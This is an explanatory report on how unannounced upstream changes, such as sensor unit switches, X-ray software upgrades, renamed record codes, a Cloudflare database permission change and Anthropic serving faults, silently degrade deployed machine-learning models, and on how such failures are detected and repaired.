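# Detecting and preventing model failures caused by unobserved upstream changes

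## How an upstream change reaches a deployed model

A deployed machine-learning model is a rule that an organisation has learned from past data and uses to predict, for example, whether a patient will deteriorate or a borrower will default. The rule only works while its inputs still mean what they meant in the past data. Other people produce most of those inputs, with their own devices, software and habits. When they change something, the predictions can go wrong even though nobody has touched the model. Statisticians and engineers usually call this "dataset shift" or "data drift".

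In a hypothetical case, a city's health service uses a model to give every care home a daily score for the chance that a resident will need emergency treatment for heat illness. The inputs are the number of residents, their average age and the outdoor temperature, which a thermometer at each home sends as a number without a unit. The service trained the model on several years of Fahrenheit readings, including winters. One spring, the supplier updates the thermometers, and they start reporting in Celsius. On the first hot day of summer, at 95°F, the model receives 35. In the training data, 35 meant a day just above freezing, when nobody got heatstroke. The model therefore gives every home a low score, the system logs no error, and no nurse gets a call.

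### Upstream processes and where changes in them begin

An upstream process is anything outside the model that produces its inputs or gives them their meaning. Here that includes the thermometer, the supplier's software and the unwritten understanding that the number is in Fahrenheit. A change in such a process is an unobserved upstream change when no input records it and nobody tells the model's operators. In this case the readings change, but the health service has no column for the unit and no email from the supplier.

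Upstream changes have several sources, and *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, gives medical examples of most of them. Some changes begin with the sensor, as when more sensitive blood tests for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, changed what a detectable level means. Some begin in software, as when a routine update to a hospital's electronic records alters the definition of a variable. Others begin in policy or working practice. For example, hospitals documented more sepsis once they were paid differently for it than for other causes of death. A supplier, whether an outside company or another department, can also alter a product or dataset it delivers.

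The categories overlap (the thermometer case arguably falls under sensor, supplier and software at once). They are useful mainly for identifying who knew about the change and could have reported it. Working out how the change affects the predictions requires a different division.

### Three things that can change

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses X for the true features of a case, such as the actual temperature outside a care home, and X* for the recorded features that the model receives. Y is the outcome, here whether the home has an emergency. The model predicts Y using only X*.

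Three quantities then describe the whole arrangement. P(X) is how common each true value is. P(Y given X) is how likely the outcome is for a given true value. P(X* given X) is how true values turn into recorded ones. Each can change while the other two stay put:

| What changes | In the heat example | Name |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) | A hotter summer brings more 95°F days | Covariate shift, a population change |
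| P(Y given X) | Homes install air conditioning, so a 95°F day causes fewer emergencies | Concept shift, a population change |
| P(X* given X) | The thermometers switch to Celsius | Recording change |

A population change is a change in the people, things or behaviour that the data describe. A recording change affects only how their true values are recorded.

The two names for population changes, covariate shift and concept shift, are older than the notation, and writers use them inconsistently. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, complain of conflicting definitions and settle on two. They illustrate these with a model that predicts whether a New York taxi passenger will tip more than 20% of the fare. On New Year's Eve, more rides start near Times Square, but the same kinds of rides earn big tips, which is covariate shift.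 In a recession, the rides look the same but passengers tip less, which is concept shift. Neither example covers faulty data, such as readings from a broken taxi meter.

Medical imaging researchers have particular reason to separate a patient's anatomy from the image of it, since scanners differ. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) includes a variable for the actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and treats the image as an imperfect measurement of it. The paper describes a model that learns to outline brain tumours from research scans, mostly of older patients, taken on a high-resolution 3-tesla machine. The model is then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines, where the patients differ (population shift) and the same patient would also produce a different image (acquisition shift). The paper argues that without the anatomy variable, one would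 conflate the two shifts.

### Why a recording change looks like concept shift

The model and anyone who studies its inputs have X*, never X. The relation they can observe is therefore P(Y given X*), and that relation depends on the recording process. For a recorded value r, summing over all the true values t that could lie behind it,

P(Y given X* = r) = Σ P(Y given X = t) × P(X = t given X* = r).

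The first factor on the right is a property of the world. The second describes what a reading of r indicates about the true temperature, so it changes as soon as the thermometers change.

Suppose that one home in five has an emergency on a 95°F day and none has one on a 35°F day. Before the update, a recorded 35 meant a true 35°F, so P(Y given X* = 35) was 0. After the update, a recorded 35 means 95°F, so the same probability is 0.2. P(Y given X = 95°F) was 0.2 both before and after, because people's response to heat did not change. But an analyst who compared recorded temperatures with outcomes would conclude that the relation between temperature and illness had changed, so the recorded data alone would indicate concept shift. Leest and colleagues describe the same effect in a music-streaming service, where a failed database join records active subscribers as inactive.

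The right repair depends on which kind of change occurred. If the homes had installed air conditioning, the service would need to retrain the model on new data. Since the thermometers switched to Celsius, it should convert the readings back to the original unit. Retraining might also work, but the new model would then do badly if someone later converted the readings back.

Two complications affect this formula. First, it assumes that once the true value is known, the reading carries no further information about the outcome. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, point out that this can fail in clinics, where doctors who suspect a disease may weigh the patient but take other patients' word for their weight. The error in the recorded weight then depends on whether the patient is ill. Second, P(X = t given X* = r) depends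 on how common each true temperature is. With noisy thermometers, an ordinary change in the weather would shift P(Y given X*) a little, even if the recording process stayed the same.

### Measuring the damage

Studies of these failures often use three measures of performance, and the thermometer affects them very differently. In one example, ten care homes have a 95°F day while their thermometers still report in Fahrenheit. Four homes have an emergency. Five homes score above the alert threshold, including three of the four that have an emergency.

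Precision is the share of alerts that are right, 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Recall is the share of emergencies that got an alert, 3 out of 4, or 0.75. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the scores rank the homes, not on the threshold. It is the probability that a random home with an emergency has a higher score than a random home without one. Four homes with an emergency and six without make 24 pairs. If the home with the emergency scores higher in 20 of them, AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

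When the units change, every reading falls from 95 to 35. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, every home's score falls by the same amount. If that puts all ten homes below the threshold, recall drops to 0 and precision is undefined because there are no alerts. But the homes are still in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.83. A team that tracked only AUROC would see nothing wrong, even if it knew every outcome.

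The closest published parallel is a clinic replacing its blood glucose monitor with another maker's, which is calibrated differently and so shifts every reading by a constant. Luijken and colleagues simulated such shifts. When they added 0.25 to every reading of a predictor whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, AUROC (which they call the c-statistic) stayed at 0.70, but the predicted risks were systematically too high. When readings were instead less precise in use than in the data used to develop the model, average AUROC fell from about 0.75 to 0.66. An unchanged AUROC is therefore weak evidence that recording has stayed the same. A partial rollout of the new thermometers, with half the homes in Celsius, would probably have disturbed the ranking too.

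### Why nobody notices

In a silent failure, predictions get worse but the system raises no error. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) contrasts well-designed software, which one hopes will warn about unexpected inputs, with machine-learning systems, which tend to fail silently. They do so because a model is arithmetic and computes a score from any numbers of the right type.

Operators do check data before it reaches the model, commonly with range rules, such as one requiring a customer's age to be between 0 and 120. The health service might reject any temperature below −20 or above 120, but a July reading of 35 would still pass after the thermometer switched from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A better rule would compare July's readings with last July's. It would catch the unit switch at once, but might well miss a recalibration that lowers every reading by two degrees. Range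 rules are good at catching impossible values such as negative ages, but as Shankar and Parameswaran note, performance can drop over time without any rule failing.

The surest check would be to compare predictions with outcomes, which engineers call labels, but labels tend to come late. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it, and that a loan was bad only months after granting it. Labels can also be distorted because people act on predictions. If a nurse visits a home after an alert and prevents an emergency by getting the residents into the shade, the correct alert is recorded as a false alarm.

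The people who make an upstream change could warn others about it, but they often don't know that anyone depends on the old behaviour. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, most of them data scientists and engineers in banking, financial technology and e-commerce. In four of the groups, machine-learning teams described anomalies they had traced to a part of the system run by somebody else, including corrupted data from third parties and tables that another team's failed job had left out of date. Teams can also miss problems in the parts they run themselves. One participant's team took a few months to notice that its own filter was discarding a quarter of its data.

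The idea that data from another team is a liability goes back at least to 2015. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, published that year by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, described "unstable data dependencies", which are input signals whose behaviour changes over time. A signal may change because it comes from another model that somebody keeps updating, or because a different team owns it and can change it whenever they like. A compiler can list which programs depend on which others, but the paper noted that similar tools for data were far less common. It also described "undeclared consumers", systems that read a model's output from a shared file or log without the knowledge of the model's owners, who therefore cannot warn the people using those systems about a change.

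The Google group also pointed out that an improvement to the input data can harm a model. Suppose the city's old thermometers had always read two degrees high. The model would in effect have learned that emergencies start at 92 degrees when they really start at 90. When the supplier corrects the fault, the readings become more accurate and the model starts to underestimate the risk. To the supplier, this is a bug fix that hardly needs announcing. The group suggested freezing a versioned copy of the signal and moving to the new one only after testing it, though this means working with stale data and maintaining several versions.

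There are four main views on how to protect models from upstream changes. The first is that suppliers should announce changes to everyone who depends on their product or data. The second is that models should use inputs that influence the outcome, in the expectation that these influences will persist when habits and record-keeping change. A related, more statistical view is that models should be trained on data from many hospitals, periods or software versions and rely only on the relationships that hold in all of them. The fourth is that some changes will arrive unannounced anyway, so the effort should go into monitoring the deployed model and correcting it when its behaviour drifts.

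## Failures that began in hospital equipment, records and practice

Hospitals are a good place to look for real cases like the thermometer one. They date their records, can often tell which machine or program produced an entry, and usually learn eventually whether the patient had the disease. Researchers can therefore run a model on years of old data and see when its predictions started to go wrong. Most of the best-documented cases were reconstructed this way, so the failing models in them were not influencing anyone's care.

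### A software upgrade on the X-ray machines

In the UK's breast screening programme, two people read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts), and the service recalls women with suspicious images for further tests. The share of women recalled is the recall rate, which is unrelated to recall as a measure of a model's performance. Researchers in Aberdeen tested how a commercial AI program called Mia would do as a reader by running it retrospectively on the mammograms of 55,916 women whom a Scottish service screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommends a recall if the score reaches a threshold, which its vendor had set in advance.

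Mia did badly from the start. At the preset threshold, it would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test data, while the service itself had recalled 5.0%. Nobody had evaluated Mia on this model of X-ray machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the threshold evidently didn't suit the machine's images. This mismatch between Mia and a new site would have existed even if the site had never changed anything.

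The researchers discovered the upgrade only when they tried to fix the mismatch. They gave the vendor about 16,000 of the screenings to work out a threshold for this service. With that threshold in place, the recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Mia's monthly recall rate on these machines rose from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%, although nobody had altered Mia. The image headers, which store technical data with each image, showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The staggered dates make the upgrade a convincing cause, since a change in the women screened would probably have affected all the machines at once.

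The human readers seem to have been unaffected. The first reader's monthly recall rate stayed in the single digits, and that reader caught about the same share of cancers before and after. When the study began, the researchers knew of no differences between the five machines. The headers included the version number throughout, but Mia used only the images to compute its scores.

The upgrade cannot explain all of Mia's 48.3% recall rate at the preset threshold, because only 18% of the 55,916 screenings took place after an upgrade. Even if Mia had recalled all of those women, it would have had to recall 36% of the others to reach that rate. Most of the excess therefore came from the initial mismatch.

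The vendor dealt with both problems by setting two thresholds, 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for later ones. The second was harder to set because so few women with cancer had come in since the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 extra cases. With the two thresholds, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%. This was still more than double the first reader's 5.4%, but Mia would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found in the test data, compared with the reader's 261. Correcting the scores automatically would be an alternative, and a notice from the machines' manufacturer could have shortened the investigation.

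*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem that a London team met with live data. The team ran Google's mammography AI silently at 12 screening sites, so it scored new mammograms but nobody acted on the scores. The trial began in late 2023, with thresholds the team had set using images from around 2016. During the first weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. The team reviewed the recall rate after about two weeks, long before it could know about missed cancers, and raised the thresholds. The rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. As in the thermometer case, the problem was not visible in the AUROC, which was 0.98 on both the old and the new data.

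The cause is less clear than in Scotland. Kelly and colleagues partly blame newer machines, again the Selenia Dimensions. In their older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on that model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. But the human readers had also changed their habits over those years, and the mix of cases had shifted.

Too few recalls are harder to notice than too many. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a Swiss programme, where a different commercial AI gave much lower scores to images from a Philips machine than to those from Siemens and GE machines. With one threshold for all three, the AI would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machine, but only 4 of the 82 found on the others. With a separate threshold for the Philips machine, it would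 still have missed 8 of the 33. A clinic that bought such a machine without adjusting the AI would mainly notice that it was getting fewer alerts.

An upgrade can also make a model better. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) tested three models on readings from 385 patients. A doctor had examined each patient with both the old and the new version of an ultrasound program that measures the stiffness of breast lumps. The models had been trained only on data from the old version. With the new version, AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for one model and from 0.872 to 0.934 for another, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for the third. All three were tested on the same patients and the same new readings, so the effect of an upgrade also depends on the model.

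### A new record system in Boston

In 2008, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record-keeping software in its intensive care units. The new system used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A patient's heart rate did not depend on the code, so this was almost purely a change in recording.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, trained models on the hospital's records to predict, from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, whether the patient would die there. Each code was a separate input. After the switch, the inputs the models had learned to rely on were empty, and the measurements arrived under codes that had been empty in the training data. The AUROC of a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees)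 fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year.

Yearly retraining did not prevent this. For each test year, the researchers trained the models from scratch on all earlier years, but just after the switch most of that data still used the old codes. Most of the models recovered slowly. One neural network, designed to handle missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data.

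Many researchers had used the hospital's data without noticing the problem. They worked with MIMIC-III, an anonymised version of its records in which each patient's dates are shifted by a random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. This meant they could not train on earlier years and test on later ones. They shuffled the patients instead, which put both sets of codes into both the training and the test data. Tested that way, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the real years. When they tested on each year using a model trained only on earlier years, the average AUROC was 0.76.

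Their repair was to have experts sort the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts. Items 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate", and three codes for different blood glucose tests became one. The researchers converted the values to common units and averaged them. This reduced the losses for all four types of model:

| Model | Largest AUROC loss with separate codes | Largest AUROC loss with clinical concepts |
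|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (the network designed for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The grouping takes expert work, and another hospital would have to do its own. Automatically matching codes by their written descriptions helped some models but not the random forest or the LSTM. Grouping also works only if somebody knows that the new code means the same as the old one. It would not help with a code that stayed the same while its meaning changed.

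Renaming can also stop a model from running. That is easier to notice than the failure of the Boston models, which still produced a score for every patient from whatever inputs remained. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 image-processing algorithms that it built for its own radiologists. One of them maps nerve fibres in MRI scans and receives only scans with a particular description. When somebody changed the description, the number of runs dropped to zero. The team saw this in a weekly email of run counts, asked the MRI technologists what had happened, and rewrote the rule that selects the scans. Until then, support staff started the algorithm by hand when a doctor asked for it.

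Another Mayo algorithm, which outlines arteries in CT scans, failed on only some patients, and the team took longer to find out why. When the algorithm produced nothing, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists reported many of the failures, but each one looked like a special case. Only an annual review that pooled the failures showed that most came from newly installed scanners, whose images were often too large or had too many thin slices for the algorithm. The team stopped sending it such images and began developing a new model.

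### New diagnosis codes and a label that moved

In October 2015, the Boston hospital changed its codes again, moving its diagnosis codes from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10). *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues), a joint project of MIT and the health news outlet STAT, studied how this would affect models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

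Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes electronic record systems. The model itself is not public, so the researchers built replicas from Epic's published list of inputs, which includes diagnoses such as diabetes and heart failure. Their results apply to these replicas and not to the commercial product. A hospital might also have retrained its model over the years, which the study did not simulate. The researchers trained the replicas on patients from 2008–2010 and measured their AUROC in that period and three later ones:

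| Replica of Epic's model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, with diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, without them | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, with diagnosis codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, without them | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The neural network that used diagnosis codes ended up barely better than chance because it had been trained only on ICD-9 codes and could not use the new ones. Yang and colleagues established this by removing the codes and retraining the network, which also fixed the problem. Without the codes, its performance was 0.013 lower in the first period and almost 0.15 higher in the last. Including them had therefore created a large risk for very little benefit.

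However, the codes made almost no difference for the logistic regression. Its AUROC fell by about 0.08 either way, so the code switch cannot be the whole explanation.

Another change affected the sepsis label. The study counts patients as having sepsis if their organ function gets worse around the time that doctors suspect an infection. It infers this suspicion from doctors' orders for antibiotics and for microbiology samples such as blood cultures. In later years the hospital took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a patient's stay in intensive care, though its use of antibiotics hardly changed. As a result, the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours into the stay to 12. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital had acquired or partnered with several others, which brought in different patients and may have changed how staff worked.

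Patients may have developed sepsis later than before. But if they fell ill at the same hour and only the time of sampling changed, then the change was in how the outcome was recorded, not in an input. Such a change makes even a comparison of predictions with outcomes unreliable, because a model can seem to get worse when only the label has changed. Yang and colleagues did not work out how much of the remaining decline came from this.

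*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* shows in numbers of patients how a sepsis model's performance declined as the model aged, also using records from the Boston hospital. Out of 100 people admitted to intensive care in 2017–2019, about 11 would have sepsis. Compared with its original performance, a model trained on 2008–2010 data would miss one more of them and raise 7 more false alarms among the other 89.

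### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

Epic's actual model was in use at the University of Michigan when COVID-19 arrived. Hospitals were filling up with patients who had a new disease, and they were cancelling elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients stayed away. This report calls that a population change, and in this case everyone at the hospital knew about it.

Yet the hospital learned of the effect on the model from its nurses, who reported getting too many sepsis alerts. It paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

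Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' impression against data from Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

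The cancelled operations could explain part of this. If healthier patients stay away, those who remain are sicker on average, and a larger share of them will trigger alerts. But that alone would not raise the total number of alerts, so the hospitals must also have had more patients whom the model scored as high-risk.

However, more alerts do not necessarily mean a worse model. In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues treat Michigan as a case of dataset shift, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been right, since Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Correct alerts could still have been a burden, because staff were short of time and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mostly for bacterial infections. Michigan had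 ample notice of the change, but it still needed the nurses to find out how the model was behaving.

Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and the alert burden remained high.

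### How common such shifts are

Published cases are a selected sample, because each one required dated records, someone with the skill to analyse them and a reason to look. Three of the studies above used records from the same Boston hospital because its database is unusually accessible. Most hospitals have not looked very hard. In the interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions monitored their models ad hoc, and a chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". On the other hand, researchers rarely publish papers about upgrades that do no harm.

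One way around this is to follow models without knowing in advance that something went wrong. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, tracked four unaltered models in routine clinical use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse. The AUROC of a model that predicts transfers to intensive care fell from 0.82 to 0.78, but its predicted risks became unreliable sooner and deteriorated more. The decline correlated much more strongly with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran, than with changes in the patients' demographics. These are only correlations from four models, but they suggest that upstream processes deserve at least as much attention as changes in the patients.

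The broadest evidence comes from *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023), which used insurance records of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The study covered 242 outcomes, including diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures. Each task was to predict one outcome in one year, and there were 1,010 tasks between 2015 and 2020. For each task, the researchers trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on the current year's data. They counted a task as shifted if the newer model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant.

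Comparing the old model with a new one is a better test than checking whether the old model's performance has dropped, because some years are harder to predict. It also catches shifts that don't lower the old model's performance. In 2020, for example, the previous year's model for colonoscopies did better than it had in 2019, but a new model did better still.

By this definition, 98 of the 1,010 tasks (9.7%) shifted. Of these shifts, 62 occurred in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted nearly all routine care. Of the 36 earlier shifts, 32 involved laboratory results, and a change in recording caused at least some of these. Laboratories use a formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, and around 2018 many laboratories in the data switched to a newer formula, whose results have their own codes. A model from 2017 could correctly predict that a patient would have a low result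 and still be marked wrong because the result now appeared under a different code. When Ji and colleagues merged the six relevant codes into a single outcome, much as Nestor's group had merged inputs, the 2017 and 2018 models performed equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.91.

Not all the earlier shifts were about recording. In 2019, the rate of inpatient consultations among people with heart failure fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, at a time when Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had stopped paying for them.

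The study also found that 93.0% of the tasks had shifted for at least some subgroup of patients. This does not mean that nearly every model fails, because an algorithm searched for the patients on whom the old model did worse than the new one, and it could use the outcome to define the group. One example is people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer, after doctors start screening at 45 instead of 50. A hospital could not identify such a group at the time of the prediction. Still, the figure shows that a stable average can hide patients for whom the model has gone out of date.

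Even the 9.7% figure is hard to apply to other settings. It comes from one region and one type of model, and it compares only neighbouring years, whereas a hospital may leave a model unchanged for much longer. It is also based on AUROC, which could miss shifts like the one in the London mammography trial, so it may well be an underestimate for models that act at a fixed threshold.

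## Failures that began with a supplier, platform or software change

Most of the failing hospital models were not influencing care. Technology companies have had similar failures in live models, and some of those failures cost a great deal of money. Cloudflare, Anthropic and Unity have each publicly described one. Their accounts include details that no outsider could have supplied, but companies choose what to disclose, and Unity was explaining a loss to its investors. The best-known analysis of an older case, Google Flu Trends, comes from outsiders who never saw the model.

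### Duplicate rows at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its bot-detection product uses a machine-learning model to score every request on whether it seems to come from a person or a bot. Website owners can block requests with low scores, which indicate bots. The model uses about 60 features of each request, which Cloudflare lists in a "feature file". Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network.

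On 18 November 2025, at 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces this file (Cloudflare, 2025). The data are spread over many machines, and users query them through tables in a database called "default", while the underlying tables are in another database, "r0". Users already had indirect access to r0, but a list of columns included only those in default. The engineers made the access explicit, so the list now included the columns in r0 as well.

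The query behind the feature file asked for the name and type of every column in a table called http_requests_features. It did not specify a database, which had made no difference while only one was visible. After the change, the same query also returned the columns from r0, which filled the file with duplicates. Nobody had changed the query or the model. The new list was more accurate than the old one but still did harm, as did the correction of thermometers that had always read two degrees high.

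The engineers were rolling the change out gradually. The query produced a bad file if it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions, and a good one otherwise. Every five minutes the network received one or the other, so it failed, recovered and failed again. Eventually the whole database had the new permissions and every file was bad.

The software that loads the features reserves memory for at most 200 of them, and the bad file contained more. Cloudflare mentions only that the number of rows more than doubled, but two copies of 60 features would have fitted, so the file must have grown by more than that. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one, and both received the same files. The new proxy had no way to handle a file above the limit, so it crashed and visitors got an error page instead of the website.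 The old proxy kept running without an error but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away many real people, while those who didn't use the scores saw no effect.

This is close to an experiment on silent failure, since the bad file was the same and only the software around the model differed. The silent failure was harmless to websites with no rules about bots, whereas the loud one took them offline. During the outage, Cloudflare moved two of its own services back to the older proxy because the damage there was smaller. But Cloudflare noticed the loud version's errors within minutes. If every customer had still been on the older proxy, the first sign of trouble would probably have been complaints from people who couldn't get into websites.

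An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and staff began to investigate a minute later. They suspected an attack because the failures came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault, and because a series of very large attacks had recently taken place. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down at the same time by coincidence, which added to the suspicion. Staff also spent time investigating a storage service whose errors were only a symptom. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had an old, good file running everywhere by 14:30, which restored most traffic. The remaining services were back to normal at 17:06.

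Cloudflare has since promised to check the files it generates as strictly as it would check files from users. A rule against duplicate feature names would have caught the faulty file in this case. The company also planned more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network, and a review of how each part of the proxy behaves when an error occurs.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

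Claude, Anthropic's language model, is an upstream process for any company that builds a product on it. In August and September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse, although Anthropic had not changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run Claude.

The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. From 5 August, some short requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers being prepared for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). These requests got worse answers. At first, the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the servers shared their load, which accidentally misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4's requests were misrouted.

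These percentages understate how many people noticed a problem. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", so if someone's first request went to the wrong server, their follow-ups probably did too. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

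Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, a type of chip designed by Google. Claude writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and picking one at random from the likely ones. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

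The remaining fault affected how the servers picked a token. To save time, they used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler (the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips) sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests. A workaround from December 2024 for a different problem had hidden the bug by chance. In late August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed that other problem at its root, and this exposed the bug. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models. It gave no figures for the share of requests affected by the corrupted text or the compiler bug.

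Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations had not detected the decline. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Another is that only 0.8% of requests were misrouted at first. Even if all of them had failed outright, the average score on live traffic would have dropped by less than one percentage point, and Anthropic describes its evaluations as noisy.

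The investigation was also slow, because privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic knew about all of these changes because its own engineers had made them, but it lacked a way to connect a change with its effects.

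Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens. It added a test for out-of-place characters before each deployment and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also decided to run evaluations continuously on the live servers, because routing errors occur only there. On 9 September, Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported two faults that the company had already resolved. Customers would have needed their own tests or an outside audit to learn of them sooner.

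### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, this time in the product built around the model. Customers who used the model directly were unaffected.

The worst of them was a bug in a change meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. From 26 March, it kept deleting the reasoning at every later turn of such a session. Claude continued to work, but without any record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments then made it hard for staff to reproduce. They fixed it on 10 April.

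On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. But while investigating the complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic made the other change on 4 March, when it lowered the default amount of reasoning because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. A message in the product explained the change, and users could choose a higher setting. Most kept the new default, but many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

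This time Anthropic could immediately confirm that its servers were not at fault, a question that had taken weeks to settle in 2025. But its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users described. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to have more staff use the same version as the public.

Other providers also report problems with their models, but a status notice is weak evidence that answers have got worse. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, initially gave no cause, and "degraded performance" can also mean slow responses or errors.

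### Bad training data at Unity

Unity makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside them. Whenever there is a chance to show a player an ad, Unity's Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to estimate how much that player would be worth to the advertiser, typically a game developer looking for new players.

In early 2022 the tool became less accurate. Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022) attributes this to a fault in the company's platform, which it does not describe further, and to the loss of value of part of the training data, partly because the company had taken in bad data from a large customer.

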